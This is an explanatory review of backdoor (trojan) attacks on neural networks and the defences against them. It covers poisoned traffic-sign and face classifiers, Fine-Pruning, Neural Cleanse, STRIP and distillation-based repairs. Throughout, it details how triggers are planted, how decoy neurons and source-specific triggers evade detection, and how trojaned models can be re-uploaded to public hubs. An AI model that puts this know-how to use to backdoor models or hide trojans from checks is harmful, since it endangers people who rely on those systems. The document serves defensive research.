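# Trojan mitigation in neural networks: whether it works in real deployments, and why no single defence covers every attack type

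## What a trojan is and what mitigation has to achieve

Training a neural network adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a set of examples. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the network. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or change the attacker chose in advance. Trojan mitigation is any step that stops this behaviour while keeping the model useful for its intended task.

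A self-driving car can use a neural network to classify traffic signs. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a stop sign that a trojaned model labels correctly. When a small yellow square is added to the bottom left corner, the model labels the same photograph as a speed limit sign. An attacker would need only a yellow sticker to cause this error on a real road.

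### How a trojan gets in, and why testing misses it

Attackers most commonly insert a trojan through the training data. An attacker takes some photographs of signs, adds the yellow square, relabels them "speed limit" and puts them in the training set. The network then learns to link the square with that label, along with everything else it is taught. The share of altered examples, called the poisoning rate, can be small. Dunnett and colleagues tested rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, mentions successful attacks at 0.005 per cent. Because relabelling leaves visible errors in the data, some attackers instead put the square only on pictures that really do show speed limits, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

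An attacker who runs the training has more freedom, because the customer sees only the finished model. This can happen when a company pays a cloud service to train its model or downloads one that someone else has trained. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a popular model from a public site such as Hugging Face, trains it a little further to add the trojan, and uploads it again under a similar name. Attackers have many possible targets, since 48.1 per cent of participants in an industry survey cited by Dunnett and colleagues used third-party weights in their own training.

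An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. Reese and colleagues discuss BadEdit, an attack of this kind on language models that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reached success rates near 100 per cent. Training in-house reduces these risks but does not eliminate them, because modern training sets draw on more web data than anyone can check.

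Ordinary testing misses the trojan because developers test a classifier on images they kept out of training, and none of those images carries the trigger. The attacker has trained the model to do well on such images. A few hundred photographs with a yellow square in the corner would expose the problem, but the tester does not know what the trigger looks like or where it appears.

Trojans are hard to find by looking inside the network. Reese and colleagues explain that when a network is much larger than its task requires, a trojan's effect on the weights can be lost among ordinary variation. Odd behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of a trojan either, because a badly trained model also misreads signs, and even a sound one can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to fool it. False alarms from such errors troubled the TrojAI teams throughout the programme.

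### What each side can reach

How much a defender can do depends on their access to the model and its training. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on trojan defences, describes a scale that runs from white-box access, where a person has the weights, training procedure and training data, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and observe outputs. Everything in between is grey-box. The same scale applies to attackers. One attacker may control the whole training run, while another can only put stickers on street signs that someone may later photograph for a training set.

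The defender in this research usually has the finished weights but cannot see how they were produced. Nearly 60 per cent of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed start after training. The defender normally also has some trusted clean examples, called reference data. Dunnett and colleagues gave their defenders 2, 10 or 100 images per class and no triggered images. For a standard German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, that is 86, 430 or 4,300 images.

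These demands are fairly easy to meet for road signs but harder to meet in medicine, where Reese and colleagues point out that suitable images can be costly to obtain. Some defences also need examples that contain the trigger, which an attacker has no reason to supply.

### Detection, mitigation and the three families

Detection aims to establish whether a model contains a trojan. Mitigation starts from the assumption that it does and tries to make the model safe to use. Reese and colleagues explain that both can fail. A detector can pass a trojaned model as clean. Mitigation generally reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean, and it may weaken the trojan without removing it. The main reason to attempt it anyway is that large models are expensive, so discarding one on suspicion is often impractical.

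Reese and colleagues sort mitigation methods into three families. The first rejects suspicious inputs while the model is running. One such method overlays each incoming picture with other pictures and checks whether the model's answer changes. The model soon stops recognising a clean stop sign under the overlays, whereas a strong trigger keeps forcing the answer "speed limit". Rejection leaves the model unchanged and may be enough for sorting a photo library, but it is not enough for driving. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kill it with FIRE* that a car cannot ignore a sign just because it has a sticker on it. The car must still identify the sign correctly.

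Input cleaning, the second family, tries to supply that answer by removing the trigger before the picture reaches the model. The defender may blur the image, add noise, or cut out a suspicious region and fill it in. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* that the trojan is still in the model, so any trigger that survives the cleaning still works. Noise can also spoil clean pictures, and methods that repaint the image with a generative model can be slow.

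Ahlers and colleagues clean the network's internal activity. They found that a trigger tends to push this activity in a consistent direction, so they estimate that direction and subtract it. This takes little compute, but the estimate requires triggered examples or knowledge of the trigger, and the defender in Dunnett and colleagues' tests has neither.

The third family corrects the model itself, and it has three main techniques:

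- **Pruning** deletes the parts of the network that serve the trojan. It relies on the idea that some units respond strongly to the trigger and do little on clean images. If the same units do both jobs, deleting them damages both.
- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on clean images in the hope of overwriting the trojan. Jin and colleagues relay a basic objection. Clean images do not activate the trojan's units, so further training on those images may hardly change them.
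- **Distillation** trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" on clean images, so that only the legitimate skill passes across. The difficulty is finding a clean teacher. One method uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model, and Dunnett and colleagues doubt that it can work where the fine-tuning has failed to remove the trojan.

### Measuring a repair

Researchers judge a repair mainly by three measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, called the target class. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the usual definition, which excludes images that already belong to the target class. A real speed-limit sign with a yellow sticker should be labelled "speed limit" anyway, so counting it would inflate the ASR. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model labels correctly. Recovery accuracy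 is the share of triggered inputs that the repaired model assigns to their true class.

The TrojAI programme combined the first two into a single score, fidelity:

Fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before] × [clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before]

Suppose a repair cuts the sign classifier's ASR from 0.98 to 0.10 and lowers its clean accuracy from 0.92 to 0.88. The first factor is (0.98 − 0.10) ÷ 0.98, or about 0.898. The second is 0.88 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.957. Their product is about 0.86.

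A perfect repair scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0. Multiplying the factors also gives crude fixes a low score. A model that labelled every picture "stop" would have an ASR of zero, but with 43 equally common signs its clean accuracy would be about 0.02 and its fidelity just under 0.03.

Fidelity, however, does not take recovery accuracy into account. If a repaired model has an ASR of 0.10 on 1,000 photographs of stickered stop signs, it labels 100 of them "speed limit". Recovery accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the ASR, here 0.90, but it can be far lower, depending on how the model labels the other 900. One repair might return 860 of them to "stop", for a recovery accuracy of 0.86. Another might return only 40 to "stop" and scatter the other 860 among "no entry", "yield" and other labels, for a recovery accuracy of 0.04. If both repairs reduce clean accuracy by the same amount,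 they get the same fidelity, although a car using the second would still drive past nearly all the stop signs.

Dunnett and colleagues criticise one defence, which caps unusually large activity inside the network, because its inventors did not report how often triggered images got their correct labels back. Ahlers and colleagues did measure this recovery accuracy, but under generous conditions, because they knew the trigger and had 100 matched pairs of clean and triggered images. In more than half of their set-ups, recovery accuracy came within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The worst result was 84.1 per cent, against a clean accuracy of 97.51 per cent, for an attack on traffic signs that tailors the trigger to each picture.

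One remedy is to report the numbers separately. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) does so, and expresses the shortfall in recovery as 1 minus the ratio of recovery accuracy to clean accuracy before the repair. Lower is better, and the two repairs above would score about 0.07 and 0.96.

The attack success rate (ASR) before mitigation also matters. Most well-known attacks are designed to achieve the highest ASR possible, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* notes that this has shaped how researchers design and test defences. A sticker that works one time in three is a weak attack by the usual standard, but it would still be an intolerable risk at a road junction.

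### Triggers and targets

The yellow square is only one kind of trigger. Dunnett and colleagues describe triggers by three properties, and *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses a similar classification. Coverage is how much of the image the trigger affects. Consistency is whether the trigger stays the same in every image or depends on the input. Mode is whether the trigger replaces pixels, adds to them or distorts the image geometrically. The three main image triggers differ as follows.

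| Trigger | What the attacker does to the photograph | Coverage | Consistency | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pastes a small square in one corner | Small area | Fixed | Replaces pixels |
| Blended | Mixes a second picture faintly into the first | Whole image | Fixed | Adds to pixels |
| Warping | Bends the picture slightly | Whole image | Depends on the input | Distorts |

The table shows typical cases, and other combinations exist. BadNets, the original patch attack, used the same patch in the same place every time. A later attack generates a different patch for each image, and a patch made for one image does not work on another. Dunnett and colleagues link the move towards input-dependent triggers to defenders' success in finding fixed ones.

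Many defences rely on one of these properties. For example, a method that searches for a small suspicious region will miss a trigger that slightly warps the whole photograph.

The attacker also makes a separate choice of target. The same yellow square could make the model classify every sign as a speed limit, which researchers call an all-to-one attack, or it could affect only stop signs. To build the narrower kind, the TrojAI team also put the trigger on other classes during training and kept their correct labels, so that the model learned to ignore it there. A defender who tried the square on a yield sign would see nothing unusual. One model can also hold several trojans. TrojAI used up to four triggers in a model, and Reese and colleagues describe a case where a red shape causes a class to be given one wrong label and a blue shape causes it to be given another. Any of these arrangements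 could in principle use a patch, a blend or a warp, so the number of possible attacks grows quickly.

Defences have not kept pace with the variety of attacks. According to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a trojan without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports that existing defences for language models are clearly fragmented across attack types. A real user may have little more than the finished model and a few trusted examples, with no sample of the trigger and no knowledge of which answer the attacker wanted. Does any single defence work against all these attacks under those conditions?

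## Patch triggers and the first defences

The yellow square on the stop sign comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of outsourced training. In its scenario, a company sends its training data and network design to an outside trainer and accepts the finished model if it scores well on images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger, but the customer has already fixed the design. *BadNets* therefore examined whether altered training examples alone could teach an ordinary network both to classify images and to detect the trigger.

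BadNets first tested its attack on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The researchers copied some of the training images, lit up a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, changed the labels and added the copies to the training set. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single pixel. Across those 90 attacks, the trojan failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

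The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 images of US signs and a network that finds each sign in a road scene and labels it "stop", "speed limit" or "warning". Gu and colleagues made three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They pasted the trigger onto images of stop signs, scaled it in proportion to each sign and relabelled the signs as speed limits. The trained networks then misclassified 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2 per cent with the bomb and 93.7 per cent with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent respectively, against 90.0 per cent for a network trained without a trigger, so a customer testing them would have had little reason for suspicion.

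The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence. This showed that a paper square could trigger a trojan trained on digital ones, though one photograph of one sign is weak evidence about real roads.

Gu and colleagues then examined the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, one of the layers that pick out visual features. Three groups of neurons there became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons also helped the trojan survive retraining. The researchers adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining the final layers and leaving the convolutional ones unchanged, a common way to reuse a downloaded model. The Swedish network scored 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger. When the researchers multiplied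 the trojan neurons' input weights by 20 beforehand, the score fell to 45.1 per cent on signs with the trigger, but also to 68.3 per cent on clean signs.

### Fine-Pruning: deleting the quiet neurons

Neurons that respond only to the trigger should be quiet on clean images, so a defender might find them without ever seeing the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on this idea. It has four steps:

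1. Run trusted clean examples through the network and record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete neurons one at a time, starting with the quietest, and check clean accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean examples.

The first neurons deleted usually serve neither the trojan nor the network's legitimate task, so removing them changes nothing. Later deletions disable the trojan, and further ones reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The defender cannot see when the trojan stops working and so must rely on the drop in clean accuracy to know when to stop. In the researchers' tests, the trojan stopped working only after they had deleted 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons.

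Fine-tuning repairs some of the damage from pruning and also guards against an attacker who expects the pruning. In an attack of this kind built by Liu and colleagues, the attacker trains a clean network, removes its least active neurons, trains the trojan into the neurons that remain, and then puts the removed ones back as decoys. A defender who prunes will delete the decoys first. On a face-recognition network, pruning did not weaken this trojan until clean accuracy had fallen below 23 per cent.

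However, the attack forces the trojan to use neurons that clean images also activate, so fine-tuning can change them. This partly answers the objection that Jin and colleagues relay, that clean images never activate the trojan's neurons. Pruning removes the neurons that clean images do not activate, and fine-tuning alters the shared ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three trojans from earlier work. The triggers were sunglasses added to photographs of faces, a noise pattern added to spoken digits, and a Post-it note on traffic signs. The table gives their results against the ordinary attacks, without decoys.

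| Task | ASR, no defence | ASR, pruning only | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, both | Clean accuracy, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The traffic-sign result is the weakest. Liu and colleagues point out that this attack counted any wrong label as a success, which makes the defender's job harder. This criterion also makes the result more informative about recovery. They calculated the attack success rate (ASR) as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. An ASR of 0.288 and a clean accuracy of 0.873 therefore imply that the repaired network read about 62 per cent of the triggered signs correctly.

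Fine-Pruning depends on the trojan having its own neurons, or at least on pruning forcing it into neurons that fine-tuning will change. The decoy attack showed that this separation is not guaranteed. Dunnett and colleagues raised a more general doubt after examining measurements from a later pruning study. They noted that most filters, the feature detectors in a convolutional layer, respond to the trigger to some degree, so the filters do not fall into separate clean and trojan groups.

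### Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues reported that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of their German traffic-sign network. They proposed working out what the trigger looks like, which is called trigger inversion, before repairing the network.

Making a traffic-sign classifier label every kind of sign as a "speed limit" normally requires changing a large part of each image. If the network has been trojaned to give that label, a small square is enough. The defender therefore searches, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the network assign images from all the other classes to it. A class that needs an unusually small change is probably the attacker's target.

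A candidate trigger has two parts. The mask, *m*, gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 that controls how far the trigger covers it. The pattern, Δ, holds the trigger's colours. Applying both to a clean image *x* gives a new image:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each possible target class *t*, an optimiser adjusts *m* and Δ to make the following sum as small as possible over the clean images:

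ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here *f* is the network, and the loss ℓ is large when the network does not classify the input as *t*. The term |*m*| is the sum of the mask values and measures the size of the trigger. The weight λ balances the loss against the trigger size. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the network still classified more than 99 per cent of clean images as *t* when the trigger was added.

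The search produces one mask size per class. To find outliers, the defender calculates an anomaly index:

Anomaly index = |mask size − median mask size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the median mask size is 100, the MAD is 20 and the "speed limit" class needs a mask of only 16. That mask is 84 below the median, so the class's index is 84 ÷ (1.4826 × 20), or about 2.8, and the defender would flag it.

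Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks. Four used the BadNets method, with a white square covering about 1 per cent of the image as the trigger. The other two, both for face recognition, used an attack that designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In a trojaned network trained to recognise 1,283 people's faces, the method correctly flagged the target class but wrongly flagged 23 others.

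The defender can then use the reconstructed trigger to repair the network, either by pruning or by unlearning. Pruning removes the neurons that the trigger activates most. On the German signs, pruning about 30 per cent of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the ASR close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. Unlearning trains the network on clean images that have the reconstructed trigger added but keep their correct labels. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data, added the trigger to a fifth of that sample and trained the network for one pass through the whole sample. The ASR on the German signs fell from 97.40 to 0.14 per cent and clean accuracy fell from 96.51 to 92.91 per cent, which gives a fidelity of about 0.96. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the ASR at 95.69 per cent, so nearly all of the reduction came from using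 the reconstructed trigger.

The reconstructed trigger does not have to match the original exactly, but pruning can fail when the match is poor. In one of the face networks, the attacker's square had a mask size of 3,481, while the reconstructed trigger had a mask size of only 311 and was in a different part of the picture. After the defender pruned 30 per cent of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked 10.1 per cent of the time, but the original still worked 87.3 per cent. Unlearning reduced the original's success rate to 3.7 per cent. Across all six networks, the highest attack success rate after unlearning was 6.7 per cent.

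These repairs used a lot of trusted data. A tenth of the German training set is about 3,500 images, far more than the 86 or 430 that Dunnett and colleagues allowed in their two tighter settings. Wang and colleagues judged the repairs by ASR and clean accuracy. Unlearning teaches the network the true labels of triggered images, so good recovery is plausible, but neither metric measures it.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and fixed, that it sends images of every class to one target class, and that it can be described as a change to the pixels. Later methods try to avoid the last assumption by searching the network's internal features.

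### STRIP: testing each input

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, left the model as it was and checked each picture on arrival. STRIP is the overlay method described earlier among the defences that reject inputs. The defender blends the incoming picture with *N* clean pictures, one at a time, and records the probabilities that the network gives to each class. The average entropy of these predictions measures how uncertain they are:

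H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability of class *i* for the *n*th blended picture. H is zero if the network assigns all the probability to one class for every blended picture, and about 5.4 if it spreads the probability evenly over 43 classes. H is therefore usually high for clean pictures and low for pictures with a strong trigger.

The defender can set the threshold without any triggered pictures. Gao and colleagues measured H for clean pictures, fitted a normal distribution and chose the threshold that would wrongly reject 1 per cent of them. They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each trojan, with 100 overlays per picture. STRIP missed 1.85 per cent of digits with a small square as the trigger and none with a heart-shaped trigger. It also missed no triggered pictures in tests on German signs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds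 of object.

Ten overlays were enough for the German signs. They added about 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that normally took 4.6, although a system could run the overlays in parallel. At this setting, STRIP would also reject one clean sign in a hundred, which is a more serious problem for a car.

Gao and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They trained a network to give random labels to blends that contained the trigger, so that its predictions would be as uncertain for triggered pictures as for clean ones. The trojan still worked 99.95 per cent of the time, and the entropy values for triggered and clean pictures became similar. But the entropy for clean pictures rose to unusual levels, which a careful defender could notice before using the model.

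STRIP relies on the trigger working on any input. If the trigger depends on the rest of the picture, blending that picture with other pictures can disable it, and the triggered picture then looks clean.

### Patches that break the assumptions

An attacker can defeat these defences while still using a patch, most simply by making it larger. On 32 by 32 pixel images of German traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged their white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Once it grew beyond 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image, the mask needed for the target class was about as large as those for other classes, so Neural Cleanse missed it. The limit depends on the task. Neural Cleanse found triggers covering up to 39 per cent of the image in the 1,283-person face network, but only up to 18 per cent for handwritten digits. A person would notice such a large patch, but in many automated systems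 nobody looks at the inputs. STRIP is less sensitive to trigger size, and made no errors in a test with a semi-transparent cartoon covering the whole image.

A patch that works in several positions causes a different problem. Wang and colleagues trained one network to respond to the same small square in nine positions across the corners, edges and centre. The trigger worked more than 90 per cent of the time in each position. One run of Neural Cleanse found and repaired only one position's trigger. Three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate below 5 per cent in all nine, but a defender who stopped after the first repair would have left working triggers in the network.

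Source-specific triggers, which affect only chosen classes such as stop signs, do more damage than ordinary patches. They are also harder to find, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first showed why in *Demon in the Variant*. They put an ordinary patch on 200 German sign images from a single class, 0.5 per cent of the training data, and relabelled them as the target class. The patch then made the network assign more than half of all images to that class, including images from classes the attacker had never altered. The network had learned to treat the patch as sufficient evidence for the target class.

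To prevent this, Tang and colleagues also put the patch on correctly labelled "cover" images, as the TrojAI team did. With relabelled images making up 2 per cent of the training data and cover images 1 per cent, the trigger worked on 98 per cent of images from the chosen class and 4.7 per cent of images from other classes. The network gave the wrong answer only when an image had both the patch and the features of a stop sign. The network's internal representations of triggered images also became much harder to tell apart from those of genuine members of the target class.

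Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with this kind of trojan, using every German sign class as the target and 32 variations of the patch. Neural Cleanse flagged the real target in only 89 of them, or 6.5 per cent. It also raised 3,096 false alarms about other classes, so fewer than 3 per cent of its warnings were correct. STRIP did little better. It had to reject 54.2 per cent of clean pictures to catch 95 per cent of triggered ones, even when the researchers took all the overlays from the target class to help it.

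Gao and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness and excluded source-specific triggers from the attacks STRIP was meant to stop. In their test, clean and triggered pictures had different entropy distributions, but a defender would need triggered examples to use the difference. Wang and colleagues proposed searching every pair of source and target classes separately. This worked for one trojan on handwritten digits, where there are only 90 pairs.

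Search time grows quickly with the number of classes. Even the ordinary search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for the 1,283-person face network. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones. For larger face networks, they estimated that a full search would take up to 17 days. Searching every pair of classes multiplies the work by roughly the number of classes, so the 5.2-hour search would take about nine months. They suggested a divide-and-conquer method whose running time would grow far more slowly, but left its evaluation to future work.

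### Do patches matter most in practice?

*Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) argues that defenders should concentrate on patches despite these failures, because subtler triggers may not work outside the laboratory. A camera sees a road sign from changing distances and angles and in changing light, any of which can destroy a faint pattern. A solid patch is more likely to remain recognisable.

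The best evidence that physical patches work comes from Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. They used the 3,205 photographs to train and test three kinds of face-recognition network. With a quarter of the training images poisoned, five of the seven objects worked at least 94 per cent of the time on all three networks. The exceptions were the white tape, which fell to 81 per cent on one network, and the earrings. The attacks still worked when the researchers blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added noise.

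The earrings worked only 58 to 85 per cent of the time, because face-recognition networks rely mostly on the centre of the face and an object at the edge has little influence. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99 per cent. An attacker therefore has to choose the object and its position with some care. Networks trained on digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones, so the attacker does not have to photograph people wearing the object.

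However, this attacker had a great deal of control. The physical triggers required altering about 15 to 25 per cent of the training data, far more than many digital attacks do. When the attacker could alter images of only 10 of the 75 people in the training set, sunglasses still worked every time, but white tape worked only 68 per cent of the time.

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks trained with one fixed trigger become far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance changes, as often happens when a printed patch is photographed. An earlier study, *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), used this weakness to build a simple defence that transforms the image. It also showed how attackers could make their triggers more robust to such changes. Wenger and colleagues trained on photographs that already varied naturally,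 and added random flips, rotations and shifts. Physical patches are therefore a realistic threat when the attacker has trained the network for the conditions in which it will be used.

The early defences handle these realistic patches badly. Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on networks trained with the six successful objects. It detected 60 per cent of the networks with dot stickers, 30 per cent with white tape, 10 per cent with sunglasses, and none with tattoos or a bandana. STRIP, set to reject 5 per cent of clean pictures, caught between 11 and 41 per cent of triggered ones, depending on the object. Real objects fade into STRIP's blended pictures more easily than bright digital squares do. They also activate many of the same neurons as ordinary faces, which is a problem for defences that rely on the trojan having its own neurons. The researchers did not test Fine-Pruning, because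 they assumed a defender with no trusted clean images for the fine-tuning.

Putting patches first is therefore reasonable for road signs and door cameras, but that does not make the existing defences adequate there. The case is weaker when an attacker can upload an image file directly. Glare, distance and viewing angle then don't affect the image, so a faint pattern across the whole picture can reach the network almost exactly as the attacker made it.

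## Blended triggers spread faintly over the whole image

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced what is now called the Blended attack, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole of an image. They assume an attacker who knows nothing about the network or the rest of the training data and can only add a few images to the training set.

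The mixing follows one formula:

x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

Here *x* is the clean image, *k* is the pattern and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula applies to each pixel separately. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the pattern has a brightness of 200 at the same spot, and α is 0.2. The new brightness is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100, or 120. If the pattern is black there, the result is 80. At this weight, the brightness of nearly every pixel changes a little, but never by more than 51.

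Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a pattern of random noise as triggers. At a blending weight of 0.2, the cartoon looks like a watermark, while the noise is hard to see. The attacker can use a low weight in the training images, which a person might check, and a higher one when attacking the trained model.

The attack was tested on a face-recognition network, using about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. Adding only 115 photographs with the noise at a weight of 0.2 gave an attack success rate of 97.43 per cent when the attacker later applied the noise at 0.5, and 53.74 per cent when the attacker kept it at 0.2. Clean accuracy was 97.82 per cent, compared with 97.83 per cent for a network without the trojan.

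Those 115 photographs are about 0.02 per cent of the whole set, but they are all labelled as the same person. The average person had about 470 photographs, so the poisoned ones would make up roughly a fifth of that person's class, which matters for defences that examine the data class by class.

Starting from a trusted network did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues took a face recognition network whose first 37 layers had been trained only on clean data and retrained just the final layer on the poisoned set. The attack then needed 1,154 poisoned photographs to reach a 92.70 per cent success rate with the cartoon, but only 11 to reach 99.86 per cent with the noise.

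### Why a search for a small mask misses the trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for a class that needs an unusually small mask, and it measures size by adding up the mask values. A blended trigger fits its formula exactly, with a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel. On a 32 by 32 image, those values add up to about 205 (1,024 × 0.2), compared with 16 for a solid 4 by 4 square. By this measure the faint pattern is a very large trigger, even though a person might not notice it. On the German signs, Neural Cleanse stopped working once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, a mask size of 196.

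The search may still detect the trojan by finding a smaller change that also activates it. But a repair based on that change can leave the real trigger working, as happened when Wang and colleagues pruned one of their face networks.

### Repairing the network without finding the trigger

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, avoided the search altogether. Their method has two steps:

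1. Fine-tune a copy of the suspect network on clean images. This copy becomes the teacher.
2. Train the original network, the student, on the same images, and penalise it when its internal activity differs from the teacher's.

The comparison uses attention maps. A layer of an image network has many channels, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at each position in the picture. The attention map squares these values and adds them up across the channels:

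A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

Here Fᵢ is the activity of channel *i*. The result shows where in the picture the layer is most active. After scaling each map to the same length, the student minimises:

classification error + β · Σₗ ‖A(teacher, l) − A(student, l)‖

The sum runs over several depths *l* in the network, and β sets how strongly the student must follow the teacher.

Dunnett and colleagues doubted that a fine-tuned teacher could help where fine-tuning itself had failed. Li and colleagues answer that adding up the channels into attention maps lets the training reach trojan neurons that clean images barely activate. They have some evidence from a BadNets patch attack, where matching the raw channels one by one left the ASR at 98.44 per cent, while matching attention maps lowered it to 3.81 per cent.

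In the blended test, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had random noise mixed in at a weight of 0.2. With 2,500 clean images for the repair, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.97 to 4.04 per cent and clean accuracy from 84.95 to 81.68 per cent. The repair thus removed about 96 per cent of the ASR and kept about 96 per cent of the clean accuracy, and the product of these gives a fidelity of about 0.92. Ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR at 36.60 per cent. Fine-Pruning left it at 93.62 per cent, probably because the last layer of this small network had too few neurons for any to serve only the trojan.

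These conditions favoured the defence. The repair used 250 images per class, more than twice the largest allowance in Dunnett and colleagues' tests, and the average ASR across six attacks was still 35.93 per cent when it used 1 per cent of the training data instead of 5. Li and colleagues also chose a different β for each attack, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy drops too far. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) judged the remaining ASR too high to ignore. Their method also matches the relations between attention maps at different depths, and they reported ASRs up to 94.85 per cent lower.

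Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, returned to deleting neurons but chose them in a new way. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited amount, picking the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Trojaned networks failed under smaller changes than a clean network did, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang explain that a trojan neuron barely activates on clean images, so a modest increase in its weights can activate it.

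The defence gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values to minimise:

c · (error after masking) + (1 − c) · (worst error after masking and disturbance)

Wu and Wang set *c* to 0.2 and allowed disturbances of up to 40 per cent. They then deleted every neuron whose mask value fell below 0.2 and did no fine-tuning afterwards. On a blended trojan in a CIFAR-10 network, this removed 233 of about 4,800 neurons. The ASR fell from 100 to 0.46 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 94.82 to 93.44 per cent, a fidelity of about 0.98. The repair needed only 500 clean images. Fine-Pruning, using the same images, left the ASR at 65.39 per cent.

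That result depends on the settings. The defence searches for the worst disturbance in one or more steps, and the 0.46 per cent came from a single step. With ten steps at the same 40 per cent limit, too many neurons looked suspicious and the ASR was 31.34 per cent. At a 10 per cent limit, more steps helped, and the ASR fell from 65.19 per cent with one step to 0.90 per cent with ten. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.72 and 94.28 per cent throughout and was highest for the repair that left the ASR at 31.34 per cent, so a defender who chose the settings by clean accuracy would have picked a bad repair. Wu and Wang recommend tuning on a trojan that the defender has planted, such as a BadNets patch, and report that a value of *c* chosen this way also worked on the blended trigger.

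Neither team measured recovery accuracy, and both tested blended triggers only on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues found that over 73 per cent of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. Larger benchmark studies have since found blended triggers to be among the hardest to remove.

### Finding the poisoned images in the training data

A company that trains its own network on outside data can try to delete the poisoned images and retrain. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, but someone who has only a finished model can't do it.

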